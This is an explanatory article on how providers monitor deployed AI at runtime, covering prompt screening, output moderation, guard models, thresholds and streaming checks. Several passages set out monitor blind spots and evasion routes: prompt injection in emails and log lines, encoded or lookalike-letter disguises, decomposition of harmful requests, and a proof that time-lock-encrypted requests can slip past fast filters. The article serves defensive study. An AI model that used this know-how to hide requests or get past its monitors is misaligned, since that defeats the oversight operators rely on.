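# Runtime monitoring of deployed generative AI: prompt screening, output moderation and session-aware detection

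## What a runtime monitor is and what it looks for

A runtime monitor is a system that reads a deployed AI model's inputs, outputs or actions and flags some of them. Companies that run generative AI (models that write text, make images or operate software on request) use monitors because training does not fully determine how a model will behave with millions of users. A model that refuses a request in one wording may comply with it in another, and some misuse is visible only across many requests. After a flag, the company may hide the answer, warn the user, close the account or, rarely, notify the police.

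Engineers also use "monitoring" for much broader work. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, sorted it into six categories after three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Most checks on prompts, answers and accounts belong to the category that covers security against attacks and misuse. The other five cover whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people experience it, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society. The report also calls the field's terminology "nascent", which is fair, since companies use different names for overlapping things. Microsoft and Amazon sell "guardrails", Google has "safety filters", OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) offers "moderation", and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) runs "classifiers".

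### The path of one request

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to read a supplier's latest email and draft a reply. The first check is prompt screening, in which a monitor examines the user's message or other input before the model answers. The monitor receives the request and any earlier conversation the application sends with it, and has to predict from these what kind of answer would follow. This check has the most power to prevent harm because it runs before the model has done anything. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Amazon's cloud service tests the input against all of a customer's chosen policies in parallel, to save time, and returns a prepared message if any of them triggers. The customer then pays for the check but not for the model. If a later check blocks the answer, the customer pays for both checks and for the blocked answer.

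Next the model runs. It may decline the request itself, which can look to the user just like a block, but that refusal comes from the model's training, not from a monitor. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text, whereas a stop by one of the company's classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) carries its own code. The response containing that code is still technically successful, so an operator who only counts errors will miss it.

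The assistant in this example is an agent, a model that can use tools, and it has to open the mailbox. Microsoft offers two further checkpoints for agents on its Foundry platform, both still in preview. The first, at the tool call, checks the action the agent proposes and the data it would send. The second, at the tool response, checks what the tool returns, here the supplier's email, which may contain instructions that someone planted for the agent to obey. A check on the tool call can stop the agent before it sends a message or deletes a file, which it may already have done by the time the final text is checked.

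Checks on tool calls and tool responses are easy to leave out. An agent's own guardrail fully replaces the guardrail of the underlying model. Microsoft gives the example of an agent whose guardrail screens the user's query and the final answer for violence but has no such control for tools. Violent content in the agent's tool calls and tool responses then goes unscanned, whatever the model's own settings are.

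After prompt screening, output moderation checks the answer while the model is writing it or before the application delivers it, so the monitor can compare the request with the actual answer. If the application holds back the whole answer until the check finishes, the monitor can withhold all of it or mask part of it. Most chat products instead stream the answer piece by piece, so what a check can prevent depends on when it finishes. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a stream midway, though the user may have read the beginning. OpenAI lets developers request moderation scores with an answer, but with streaming the scores arrive only after the full text exists, when an application that displays text as it arrives has already shown everything. OpenAI can also delay the stream for users it suspects of violations until an extra check is complete, and if the answer fails the check, the user sees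 none of it.

The output check's accuracy depends partly on what the earlier stages pass to it. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a safety system for small language models that answer single questions from a set of documents. The system makes four decisions in order: whether to admit the request, how to handle it, whether there is enough evidence to ground an answer, and whether to release the answer. Withholding the earlier evidence from the release decision, with every check still in place, reduced that decision's accuracy from 96.0% to 69.5%. Each request stood alone, so the result does not carry over directly to long conversations, but it is evidence against judging a system by its list of filters.

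Delivery is the dividing line. Everything before it can change this answer, and everything after it can change only what happens next.

What happens next depends on what the log contains. Zhou and colleagues record the checks a request passed as well as those it failed, because they consider letting a request through to be a decision too. What commercial providers log depends on privacy terms as much as on safety needs. For most of its cloud models, Google may store a customer's prompts for up to 90 days, but only if a classifier has found suspicious activity, and customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. For powerful models from other companies, which it designates "Advanced AI", Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, its separate Gemini interface for developers keeps prompts and responses for 55 days.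 The 30-day and 55-day logs would not cover the whole of a plan that someone pursues over three months.

Later analysis works from such records, or from signals left by the earlier checks. Microsoft's guardrails run synchronously, while the service is producing the answer, and its separate abuse monitoring looks for recurring content or behaviour. When the monitoring finds indicators of abuse, it selects a sample of the customer's prompts and answers. By default an AI model reviews the sample, with human reviewers as necessary. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for concerns about an account. This can expose, for instance, an automated influence operation in which no single request looks like a violation.

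Human review usually comes last and cannot withdraw an answer the user already has. Reviewers see the flagged material in context, which OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) defines as the exchange itself, the surrounding conversation and relevant patterns of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case, and OpenAI notifies law enforcement when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

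### Message, exchange, session and account

Monitors differ in how much context they use. A message is a single user input or model output. An exchange is a prompt and the model's answer. A session is one continuous conversation or agent run, made of many exchanges, and an account is the identity under which somebody opens sessions. Session-aware monitoring evaluates a message based on what came before it in the session. Account-level monitoring links the separate sessions of one user or group of accounts.

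In practice the provider often cannot tell who the user is. When a business builds a product on OpenAI's models, OpenAI's customer is the business, and OpenAI cannot tell the product's users apart unless the business sends a "safety identifier", a stable code for each person. OpenAI recommends these codes but does not require them. For visitors who have not logged in, it accepts a session ID instead, but then it cannot link a visitor's sessions, so someone who returns the next day looks like a new user. The codes also do not carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so a business has to send the same one again in each. Businesses have an incentive to send the codes because OpenAI can then block one person, rather than cut off the whole organisation over repeated violations by a few users.

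### What monitors look for

| What the monitor looks for | Signal | Where it usually shows |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content | Classifier scores for each category of harm; matches with known illegal images; lists of blocked terms | One message or exchange |
| Prompt injection | Instructions to the agent inside a web page, email or file | Tool response or attached document |
| Leaked private data | Text that looks like personal identifiers | The answer, or data on its way to a tool |
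| Harmful agent actions | A proposed tool call that does damage or departs from the user's task | Tool call, or a series of them |
| Distress or planned violence | Statements of intent; warning signs that accumulate | Sometimes one message, often a session or several |
| Abnormal account behaviour | Sudden spikes in activity; repeated flags; many similar requests | Account or group of accounts |
| Service faults | Errors, delays, missing check results, declining quality of answers | The system as a whole |

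Prohibited content is the oldest of these targets and has the most mature tools. OpenAI's moderation model scores thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm, sexual content and advice on illicit acts. Companies can also detect known images of child sexual abuse without judging their content. Anthropic, for example, compares a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each uploaded image with databases of known material. This method detects only material already in the database, so detecting new material requires a classifier.

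The thirteen categories in OpenAI's model do not include prompt injection or private data, so a developer who relies on that model alone has no check for either. Microsoft lists both as separate risks, along with "task adherence", or whether an agent keeps to its assignment. Unlike most risks, private data is often best handled by editing the text instead of blocking it. According to AWS's *Create your guardrail*, Amazon's filter can remove or mask sensitive information, so the user still receives the rest of the answer.

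Distress and planned violence are much harder to detect. One category covers speakers who express an intention to harm themselves, and it works on a single message. But OpenAI writes that some risks only become clear over a long conversation or across several, and that a user planning violence may never mention the target, the means and the timing. People also discuss violence because the news has frightened them or because they are writing a novel. Recognising these risks is closer to forming a clinical impression than to matching keywords, which is presumably why OpenAI brings in mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases.

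The table includes service faults because a monitor is itself software that can break. OpenAI's moderation step sometimes returns an error in place of scores, so an application has to check for an error before it reads the result. Otherwise, it can treat an unchecked answer as one that passed moderation. This is an example of a silent failure, which is a failure that raises no alarm.

### Scores, thresholds and the problem of rare harm

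Most monitors produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and raise a flag when it reaches a threshold chosen by the operator. Scores can measure different things. Google's *Safety and content filters* distinguishes the probability that an answer belongs to a category of harm from the severity of the harm. It includes a sample response that the filter blocked as dangerous content with a probability score of 0.95 and a severity score of only 0.43. OpenAI's documentation describes a still from a war film that scores above 0.8 for violence. The score is correct because the picture depicts violence, but most operators would still want to allow it. Refusals can also raise flags because they may discuss the harmful subject matter. OpenAI therefore advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as automatic decisions to block.

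A threshold can also become outdated when the provider changes the model that produces the scores. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its model and warns that policies built on particular score values may need recalibration. Google leaves the configurable filter of an already released model unchanged, which keeps thresholds valid. Neither approach is clearly better, since Google's customers don't get an improved detector until they move to a newer model.

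Four quantities describe how well a monitor does at a given threshold:

- Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful.

Lowering the threshold raises recall and the false-positive rate together. Precision depends on both of them and also on the base rate, which is a fact about the users and which no adjustment of the monitor can change:

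precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful. The monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, which most people would consider very good. It wrongly flags one in 2,000 harmless conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
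| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |

The monitor raises about 5,090 flags, of which 90 are correct, so its precision is 1.8%, or about one harmful conversation in every 57 flagged. Better recall would hardly help, since a monitor that caught all 100 harmful conversations would still have a precision just under 2%. Lowering the false-positive rate helps more. At 0.005%, a tenth of the original rate, precision rises to about 15%. For half the flags to be correct, the rate would have to fall to roughly 0.0009%, or nine in a million harmless conversations. Precision also rises with the base rate. If 10,000 of the 10 million conversations were harmful, the original monitor would have a precision of about 64%. This is why the same tool can look excellent on a test set in which half the examples are harmful but poor in deployment.

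Whether 1.8% is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag only starts a second, more careful automated check, 5,000 false flags do little harm. If it closes the account, the company shuts out 5,000 innocent people to stop 90 guilty ones. The rate is also too low to justify referring cases to the police.

The unit of counting matters just as much, because a published error rate means little unless readers know whether it refers to messages, exchanges, sessions or accounts. Suppose the 0.05% applied to each message instead of each conversation, each conversation had 20 user messages, and errors were independent. The chance of at least one false flag in a harmless conversation would then be about 1%, and the 10 million conversations would produce nearly 100,000 false alarms.

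Recall is also harder to measure than precision. A company can estimate precision by reviewing what the monitor flagged, but to measure recall it would need to know how many harmful conversations the monitor missed, and nobody reviewed those.

### How the main providers arrange the layers

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared four providers using their documentation from May 2026 and found four designs. Amazon sells a layer that the customer configures, Anthropic runs enforcement on its own servers, OpenAI offers a free separate classifier, and Google uses thresholds for each category of harm. This classification is a useful first approximation, but the current documentation shows that some of these companies run more than one layer, and who controls each layer matters more than which company sells it.

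OpenAI's separate moderation endpoint scores text or images only when an application requests it. It doesn't block anything, so the developer has to decide what to do with the scores. Since Ansari's comparison, OpenAI has documented an option to get the scores in the same request as the model's answer, but the model still generates normally and the developer still has to act on the scores.

Customers can set the configurable filters at Google, Microsoft and Amazon to block content, but the defaults differ. Google's adjustable filter covers hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, and is off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. Microsoft assigns a default guardrail to every model, and customers need its approval to turn off the content filters on models it sells directly. Amazon's customers assemble a guardrail from separate policies and pay for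 the ones they pick. Amazon's content filters do not check the model's reasoning, the working text that some models write before their answer.

Built-in enforcement is the layer that customers cannot remove. Anthropic's streaming classifiers are always on and can halt an answer. When a classifier suspects misuse, such as an attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can also steer the answer by adding instructions to the model's prompt. Ansari calls this arrangement opaque, though Anthropic now returns a policy category and a short explanation with a refusal. Customers cannot set the threshold. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, Gemini models also have fixed protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, which stay active even when the adjustable filter is off.

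Besides the voluntary endpoint, OpenAI has a built-in layer that sorts requests to its models by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high risk levels gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, some requests in those two fields go through a further automated check before the answer comes back, which does not in itself mean that the user has broken a rule.

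The same model can therefore be monitored quite differently depending on how a person accesses it. When someone uses Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through Google's cloud, prompts and responses are stored for up to 30 days, and the customer must agree to share them with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. In May, Ansari had recorded a 60-day period for Google's "Advanced AI" tier, so even a careful comparison goes out of date within months.

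## Screening the prompt before the model answers

Prompt screening runs while the user waits, so it adds delay as well as using computing power. Comparing the prompt with a fixed list takes the least time and computing power. Small classifiers, guard models and general language models with a written policy take progressively more of both, but they handle unanticipated wording better.

### Fixed rules and known files

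A fixed rule checks whether the raw text matches anything on a list, which may include banned words, web addresses or patterns that each cover many strings. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, suggests blocking keywords and addresses associated with child sexual abuse material, alongside other tools. Rules run in almost no time, and an engineer can see exactly which pattern caused a block.

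Word lists miss harmful prompts that use unlisted wording, and they flag harmless prompts that contain a listed phrase. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, measured the second kind of error. They searched 777,453 English chatbot conversations for patterns associated with eight kinds of hostile or coercive language, then had a language model judge a sample of the matches. It judged 37.6% of them genuine. The share was 82.4% for phrases that try to cancel a chatbot's instructions, 11.5% for profanity and 1.3% for identity-based hate. The patterns for "demanding speech" often matched harmless classification tasks in which the user insisted on a yes-or-no answer. A word list is therefore a reasonable tool for phrases with hardly any innocent use, but a poor one for rude words.

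Rules also work well against mechanical disguises, such as encoding a request or swapping letters for lookalikes from another alphabet. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built a pre-filter that checks for four such disguises. In their test, it caught all 50 disguised attacks and raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless lines, without calling a language model. But it blocks only when it finds a known marker, so an attack in ordinary prose passes to the next check.

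Developers can screen images and videos by comparing their hashes, or digital fingerprints, with those of known files, much as they check text against a word list. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so companies use perceptual hashes, which are based on what the picture looks like and still match if a copy is resized or compressed. A developer needs both the hashing software and a list of hashes to compare against, and OpenAI warns that not every service supplies both. Child-protection organisations such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children maintain the lists.

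### Small trained classifiers

A trained classifier scores a text or image by what it has learned from labelled examples, so it can also flag material that is on no list. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that users have uploaded abuse images and asked ChatGPT to describe them in detail. The company therefore ran both hash matching and a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn on uploads. These checks can stop the model from complying.

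In November 2026 OpenAI released its own image classifier. OpenAI estimates that it would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive images (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). Each flag would be about twice as likely to be right. The estimate doesn't include the share of flags that are right, but one early user, the company fal, reported that its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material.

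Average figures can hide large differences between groups. OpenAI's own evaluation found that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups it reported. If the test images are representative, the same threshold protects some children much less than others. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that makers of rival classifiers publish no comparable figures, so nobody can tell whether theirs do better.

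Text classifiers have a different gap, which comes from how their makers define the categories. The moderation classifiers of the early 2020s scored toxic content, such as hate or sexual material. Zeng and colleagues studied conversations from 2023 that came with labels from OpenAI's classifier of that time, so they could compare its flags with those of their word list. Of 31,755 messages that the word list flagged, the classifier had marked 10.2% as harassment or hate, and 38.6% as harmful in at least one category. It missed bullying demands and attempts to override the chatbot's instructions, because neither needs to contain a toxic word.

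Because the word list has low precision, much of this gap consists of its false positives. The attempts to override instructions are firmer evidence, since most of those matches were genuine. In a sample of 223 messages that the classifier had marked as harassment or hate and the word list had not, only 8.1% were aimed at the chatbot. Most of the others asked the chatbot to produce something toxic, such as a racist joke. Using both detectors together still misses cases, as a check of 29 messages that neither had flagged found four. That sample is tiny, and the traffic came from a site where people test and compare chatbots, so none of these rates carries over to an ordinary product. Still, the comparison gives a good reason to ask what a classifier's categories cover before asking how accurate it is.

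The simplest text classifiers work from word statistics. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) tested one that weights each word by how distinctive it is and passes the weights to a large set of decision trees. Its accuracy was about 95% on Chinese questions about law and compliance, the field it was trained on, but 53.29% on a broader Chinese safety benchmark. Its scores were also unreliable as probabilities, differing from the actual frequencies by 13 percentage points on average. This makes thresholds hard to set, because a score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such prompts are harmful.

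The word-statistics classifier wasn't especially fast either. It took 38.91 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, including the time to split the text into words and compare it with stored examples. A neural network with 322 million parameters, small by current standards, took 21.77 milliseconds on a specialised chip. Chen combined them so that the classifier settled the prompts it was confident about and passed the others to the network. In a live test, the classifier settled 123 of 130 prompts by itself, and the average prompt took 41.63 milliseconds. This arrangement frees the expensive chip for other work but doesn't shorten the user's wait.

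### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether text breaks a written policy. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, helped establish the format, in which the model takes a list of harm categories and a conversation and returns a short verdict. Because the model processes whole sentences in context, it can distinguish a threat from a news report about one more reliably than a word count can. But it has billions of parameters and generates its output one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, so each extra word of output adds delay.

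This matters most for guard models that write out their reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning tends to improve accuracy, but one such model, GuardReasoner, writes about 270 tokens of it for each decision. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to keep the accuracy without generating the text. During training, the written reasoning was replaced with internal states, one task at a time. In use, the model feeds its last internal state back in as the next input and stops when its estimated probability that the reasoning is complete passes a threshold. The largest version needs fewer than two of these steps on average. A separate small model can explain a verdict afterwards on request, which takes about a quarter of a second more.

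The comparison below uses their measurements. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with 100 as the best possible score. The first column gives the F1 score for detecting harmful requests, the task that matters for prompt screening. The second averages that score with the scores for detecting harmful answers and detecting refusals.

| Guard model | F1 on requests | Mean F1 on three tasks | Time per input |
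|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 68.80 | not applicable | 29 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, strict reading | 76.46 | 82.82 | 64 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, loose reading | 83.72 | 84.50 | 64 ms |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | 80.98 | 83.95 | 792 ms |
| RealGuard, 8 billion | 82.82 | 84.91 | 57 ms |

RealGuard is about fourteen times as fast as GuardReasoner and slightly more accurate, so writing out the reasoning appears unnecessary for routine decisions. On requests alone, Qwen3Guard scores higher if the operator reads its labels loosely. Switching between the strict and loose readings changes its score by more than seven points, far more than the gap between the best models, so how strictly an operator reads the labels can matter more than which of these models it picks.

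Because F1 includes precision, these scores depend on the benchmarks' base rates and do not carry over to real traffic. The times are for inputs processed in batches of eight and would differ for a service under a different load.

### A general model with a written policy

An operator can also give the policy text and the prompt to a general language model that has had no special training, and ask whether the prompt violates the policy. The operator can then change the rules by editing the text, without retraining the model, but screening is usually slower than with a specially trained model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers fall between the two approaches, because the company trained them from a written policy.

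Koutidis and colleagues measured that drawback in a security setting. Their language model reads alerts from a company's computers and recommends responses, such as blocking an address. Attackers can write text into the logs behind those alerts, so any log line may contain an injected instruction. The test used 1,000 harmless log lines and 200 attacks hidden in plausible ones. A general model with 14 billion parameters first classified them in a single call with no added checks. Then the same model ran behind NeMo Guardrails, an open toolkit that checks both the input and the output.

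Recall rose from 25.0% to 94.5%, while false positives rose from none to one in 1,000. The underlying model was the same, so the improvement came from the guardrail layer. For example, the instructions for its input check mention encoded text, and detection of one type of encoded attack rose from two of 15 cases to all 15. Most of the remaining misses were requests from one benchmark that the check treated as ambiguous. The false-positive result is weak evidence because the harmless lines were ordinary system logs and one error is too few to estimate a rate.

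Median time rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. A blocked line needs one model call and takes about half a second. A line that passes needs an input check, the main model's answer and an output check, one after another, so the longest waits fall on harmless traffic. Some of the 14 seconds goes to the main model's answer, which an unguarded application would also need. The tests ran on a single desktop-class machine, and faster hardware would shorten the waits but not reduce the number of calls. Koutidis and colleagues conclude that the set-up suits responses that a person approves anyway, but is too slow for anything immediate, such as a login.

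A cascade, in which a small monitor reads everything and passes suspicious cases to a stronger one, can reduce screening time, but it can catch only the attacks that its first stage flags. With a model of 3 billion parameters as the first stage, the median time fell to 0.18 seconds, but recall fell to 58.0%. The small model classified attacks written as normal log text as harmless, so the stronger check never received them. Sending the small model's "harmless" verdicts to the full guardrail for confirmation brought recall back to 95.0% but used more calls than having no cascade at all.

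Uber, the ride-hailing company, got a general model to work much faster. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the model a list of what a particular agent is for and a list of what it must refuse. The team considered three alternatives: comparing the prompt with stored examples, doing that first and using a model for unclear cases, and training a classifier for each agent. The stored examples needed constant upkeep, and the trained classifier did worse on agents it had not learned from, while a general model needed only new lists.

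The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, while the model Uber chose approved 99% to 100%. Uber's model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, which made it faster than a conventional model with 8 billion. It let through 15% of a generic set of attacks, compared with 7% for the 8-billion model. Uber accepted the higher rate because it had no use for a guardrail that turned away legitimate customers.

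The guardrail is fast because the model writes only one token, allow or block, and the system reuses the stored computation for the instructions and policy, which are the same every time and make up about 93% of the input. Under loads of 5 to 50 requests a second on one chip, the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds. Ninety per cent of calls finished within 57 to 61 milliseconds and 99% within 77 to 104, excluding network and application time. Pal and colleagues report that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks under 1% of interactions and wrongly allows under 2%. The blocking figure presumably excludes prompts over the length limit, 2.1% of traffic, which the system rejects unread.

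The most useful finding is that a screening policy was more accurate when it listed permitted requests than when it listed forbidden ones. On a benchmark of messages to and from four kinds of agent, a list of forbidden requests alone gave 71.2% accuracy. It caught 87.2% of attacks but only 14.5% of harmless requests outside the agent's job, such as asking a banking assistant to book a flight. A list of permitted requests, revised once after a review of the errors, reached 95.9% accuracy. Adding the forbidden list to it raised detection slightly but increased the share of legitimate messages wrongly blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%.

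The benchmark favours this approach because its labels come from the same permitted lists that the guardrail enforces. Permitted lists suit a banking or travel assistant far better than a general chatbot, whose job has no clear boundary. The guardrail judges each message separately, so Pal and colleagues did not test attacks spread over several turns.

### Questions with innocent and harmful askers

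Some questions use the vocabulary of wrongdoing for a legitimate purpose. For example, a worried person might ask a lawyer whether posting radical slogans on a foreign platform is a crime under a particular article of the criminal code. Chen collected such legal and compliance questions in Chinese, together with real violations and disguised attacks. Two annotators labelled each prompt, and a third reviewer settled their disagreements.

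The 322-million-parameter network wrongly flagged 85 of the 238 legitimate questions in the test set, or 35.71%, before it had any training on this material. Another classifier, which encodes the question and the possible verdicts separately and then compares them, flagged 215, or 90.34%. Chen attributes these errors to alarming keywords outweighing the phrasing that marks a question as an enquiry. The results fit this explanation, but the study did not examine the networks' internal workings.

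Training on examples from the field reduced the first network's errors to one in 238, or 0.42%, but lowered its accuracy on the broader safety benchmark from 60.33% to 56.81%. Mixing older, general examples into the training raised that accuracy to between 64% and 65%. Even a rate of 0.42% would mean more than 400 false flags for every correct one at the base rate in the earlier example.

Better training can teach a classifier to distinguish a question about a crime from a plan to commit one, but it can't help when the harmless and harmful requests are worded identically. Suppose 1,000 people ask, in the same words, which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and 999 of them want to avoid an accident while one intends harm. A monitor that receives only the prompt must give all of them the same score, so any threshold will either block all 1,000 or allow all 1,000.

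When a prompt could come from either an honest or a malicious user, a company can still make a sensible choice about whether to answer, but that choice is a policy decision. People can be hurt by not knowing the dangers of cleaning products, which is a reason to answer questions about them. A detailed question about making a weapon may justify refusal, even if that means turning away many honest students. The model's answer can provide more evidence, since it may stay at the level of a safety label or go much further, and so can the user's other requests. Screening each prompt separately can miss decomposition, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless.

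### A theoretical limit on filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that, under certain assumptions, no filter can catch every harmful prompt for some models. The proof applies to filters that run much faster than the model they protect and let ordinary prompts through. Designers may test prompts on the model while building the filter, but the filter does not have full access to the model's internals in operation. The proof also assumes that there are a great many different ordinary prompts and that time-lock puzzles exist, which is a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography.

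A time-lock puzzle is quick to create and slow to solve, however many computers work on it in parallel. The version in the proof asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes, p and q, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without the primes, the only known way to get the answer is to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times, each step needing the result of the one before. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can first reduce the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

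A small example shows the shortcut. Let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n is 77 and the exponent is 1,024. The slow route takes ten squarings and gives 16. The puzzle's maker divides 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, keeps the remainder 4, and computes 2^4, which is also 16. In practice the primes are hundreds of digits long, and the maker can make the slow route take as long as they like by choosing a large enough t.

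The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful request inside an innocent-looking prompt:

1. The attacker encrypts the request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together form a string of bits that looks random.
2. A language model normally picks each word partly at random. The attacker runs one that writes ordinary prompts, but supplies the string in place of the random choices. The result reads like any other prompt from that source.
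3. The target model works backwards from the prompt to the string, spends the time to solve the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A fast filter does not have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the string from real randomness or the prompt from an innocent one. Much of the technical work goes into making the puzzle itself look random, because a product of two primes does not.

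If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key that the attacker can use, the result extends to every filter that runs in polynomial time (roughly every practical one), including filters more powerful than the model. Ball and colleagues also extend the argument to filters that rewrite prompts and to output filters. For output filters, they show that a model can give answers whose harm no efficient filter can detect. That proof defines harm using a hypothetical judge, which is constructed to be able to solve the hidden puzzle.

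All of these results state only that a troublesome model exists. The target model has a built-in routine for unpacking hidden strings, and the paper concedes that this behaviour may be contrived. But it argues that theoretical security flaws have led to disasters before, as in a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that cost over $60 million. The results are a fair reason to distrust any promise that an external filter will make an arbitrary, untrusted model safe. They don't estimate how many real attacks a filter misses or give any reason to think that commercial models decode prompts in this way.

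The assumption about speed is closer to practice, since companies do choose monitors that use much less computation than the models they protect. The main theorem does not cover a filter as capable as the model, but Ball and colleagues reply that a company with such a filter could use it in place of the model, and would still have to make sure that the filter was safe. The theorem also applies only to checks on the prompt. If a hidden request leads to a plainly dangerous answer, a check on the answer can still catch it, and Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

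## Checking the answer while it is being written

Most chat products stream the answer as the model writes it, so the user has read most of a long answer by the time it is complete. To prevent harm, a monitor has to judge a prefix (the part of the answer written so far), or the application has to hold text back.

### Holding back, stopping midway and checking at the end

An application can buffer the whole answer and display nothing until the check is finished. It can display text immediately and stop when the monitor raises a flag. It can also display everything and check the finished answer, which uses the fewest resources. A compromise is a small buffer that keeps the display a fixed number of tokens behind the model.

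Suppose a model writes a 600-token answer at 50 tokens a second, the second half is harmful, and the monitor raises a flag after 20 tokens of harmful text.

| Arrangement | Extra wait for the first words | Harmful tokens the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer the whole answer | 12 seconds, plus the check | 0 |
| Display at once, stop on a flag | none | 20 |
| Stay 40 tokens behind, stop on a flag | 0.8 seconds | 0 |
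| Display at once, check at the end | none | 300 |

The small buffer works well here because the monitor detects harmful text quickly. If the monitor needed 60 tokens to do so, 20 harmful tokens would reach the user. How much that matters depends on the subject. One sentence of abuse is enough to hurt its reader, but the first sentence of a long technical procedure is of little use alone.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, tested a system with a 40-token buffer. When its monitor flags the text, the system rolls the answer back and steers the model towards a safer continuation, retrying up to five times. On a test set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of a small model's answers that an automated judge rated safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The rollbacks made users wait for an average of 70 extra tokens, or 101 when the model also wrote out its reasoning.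 Ordinary users would wait less because harmless answers rarely trigger a rollback.

Images, video and speech need different checks from text. Many image generators refine the whole picture over a series of steps, so a classifier can judge little from an early version. The user has to wait for the finished picture anyway, so checking it before display adds little delay. The same is true of a short video, though checking every frame takes a lot of computation and checking only a sample can miss a brief scene. Live speech is more like streamed text, but the application can't retract a sentence once it has been spoken, and a transcript doesn't show whether the voice imitates a real person.

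### Judging an unfinished answer

The simplest way to monitor a stream is to send the unfinished answer to an ordinary guard model repeatedly. Zhao and colleagues simulated this with a check every 32 tokens. Each check processes the answer from the beginning, so the work grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. For an answer of 1,024 tokens, the guard model would make 32 checks and process 32 × (1 + 2 + … + 32) = 16,896 tokens, more than 16 times the length of the answer. Storing and reusing the earlier computation avoids much of this repetition, but the software has to support it.

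Qwen3Guard-Stream processes each token once and, after each one, rates the text so far as safe, controversial or unsafe. Its weights are public, so a developer can run it alongside any model. It is slightly less accurate than the version that waits for the complete answer. At 8 billion parameters, the two averaged F1 scores of 81.1 and 83.9 on English answers.

To measure how quickly the monitor reacts, human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers. In nearly 86% of them, the monitor's first flag fell within that sentence. Reasoning text was harder because it is long and informal. In 569 examples that included reasoning, the monitor detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time. A buffer that suits plain answers may therefore be too short for a model that displays its reasoning.

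Judging every token also creates many chances for error. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes the usual test rule for streaming monitors, which counts a whole answer as unsafe if the monitor is triggered at any point. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless token in 10,000 and its errors were independent, a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens would have a 9.5% chance of being cut off. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would differ, but the risk still grows with length. Qwen3Guard-Stream reduces false alarms by requiring two flagged tokens in a row.

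Training the monitor is also difficult because people label whole answers, while the monitor has to judge unfinished ones. A harmful answer may begin with a harmless introduction. Zhao and colleagues labelled each position in an answer by having several models continue from there. They marked a position as unsafe only if at least 85% of the continuations turned out unsafe or controversial and a large model also judged the text up to that point unsafe on its own. They added the second condition because models sometimes continue harmless text in a harmful way.

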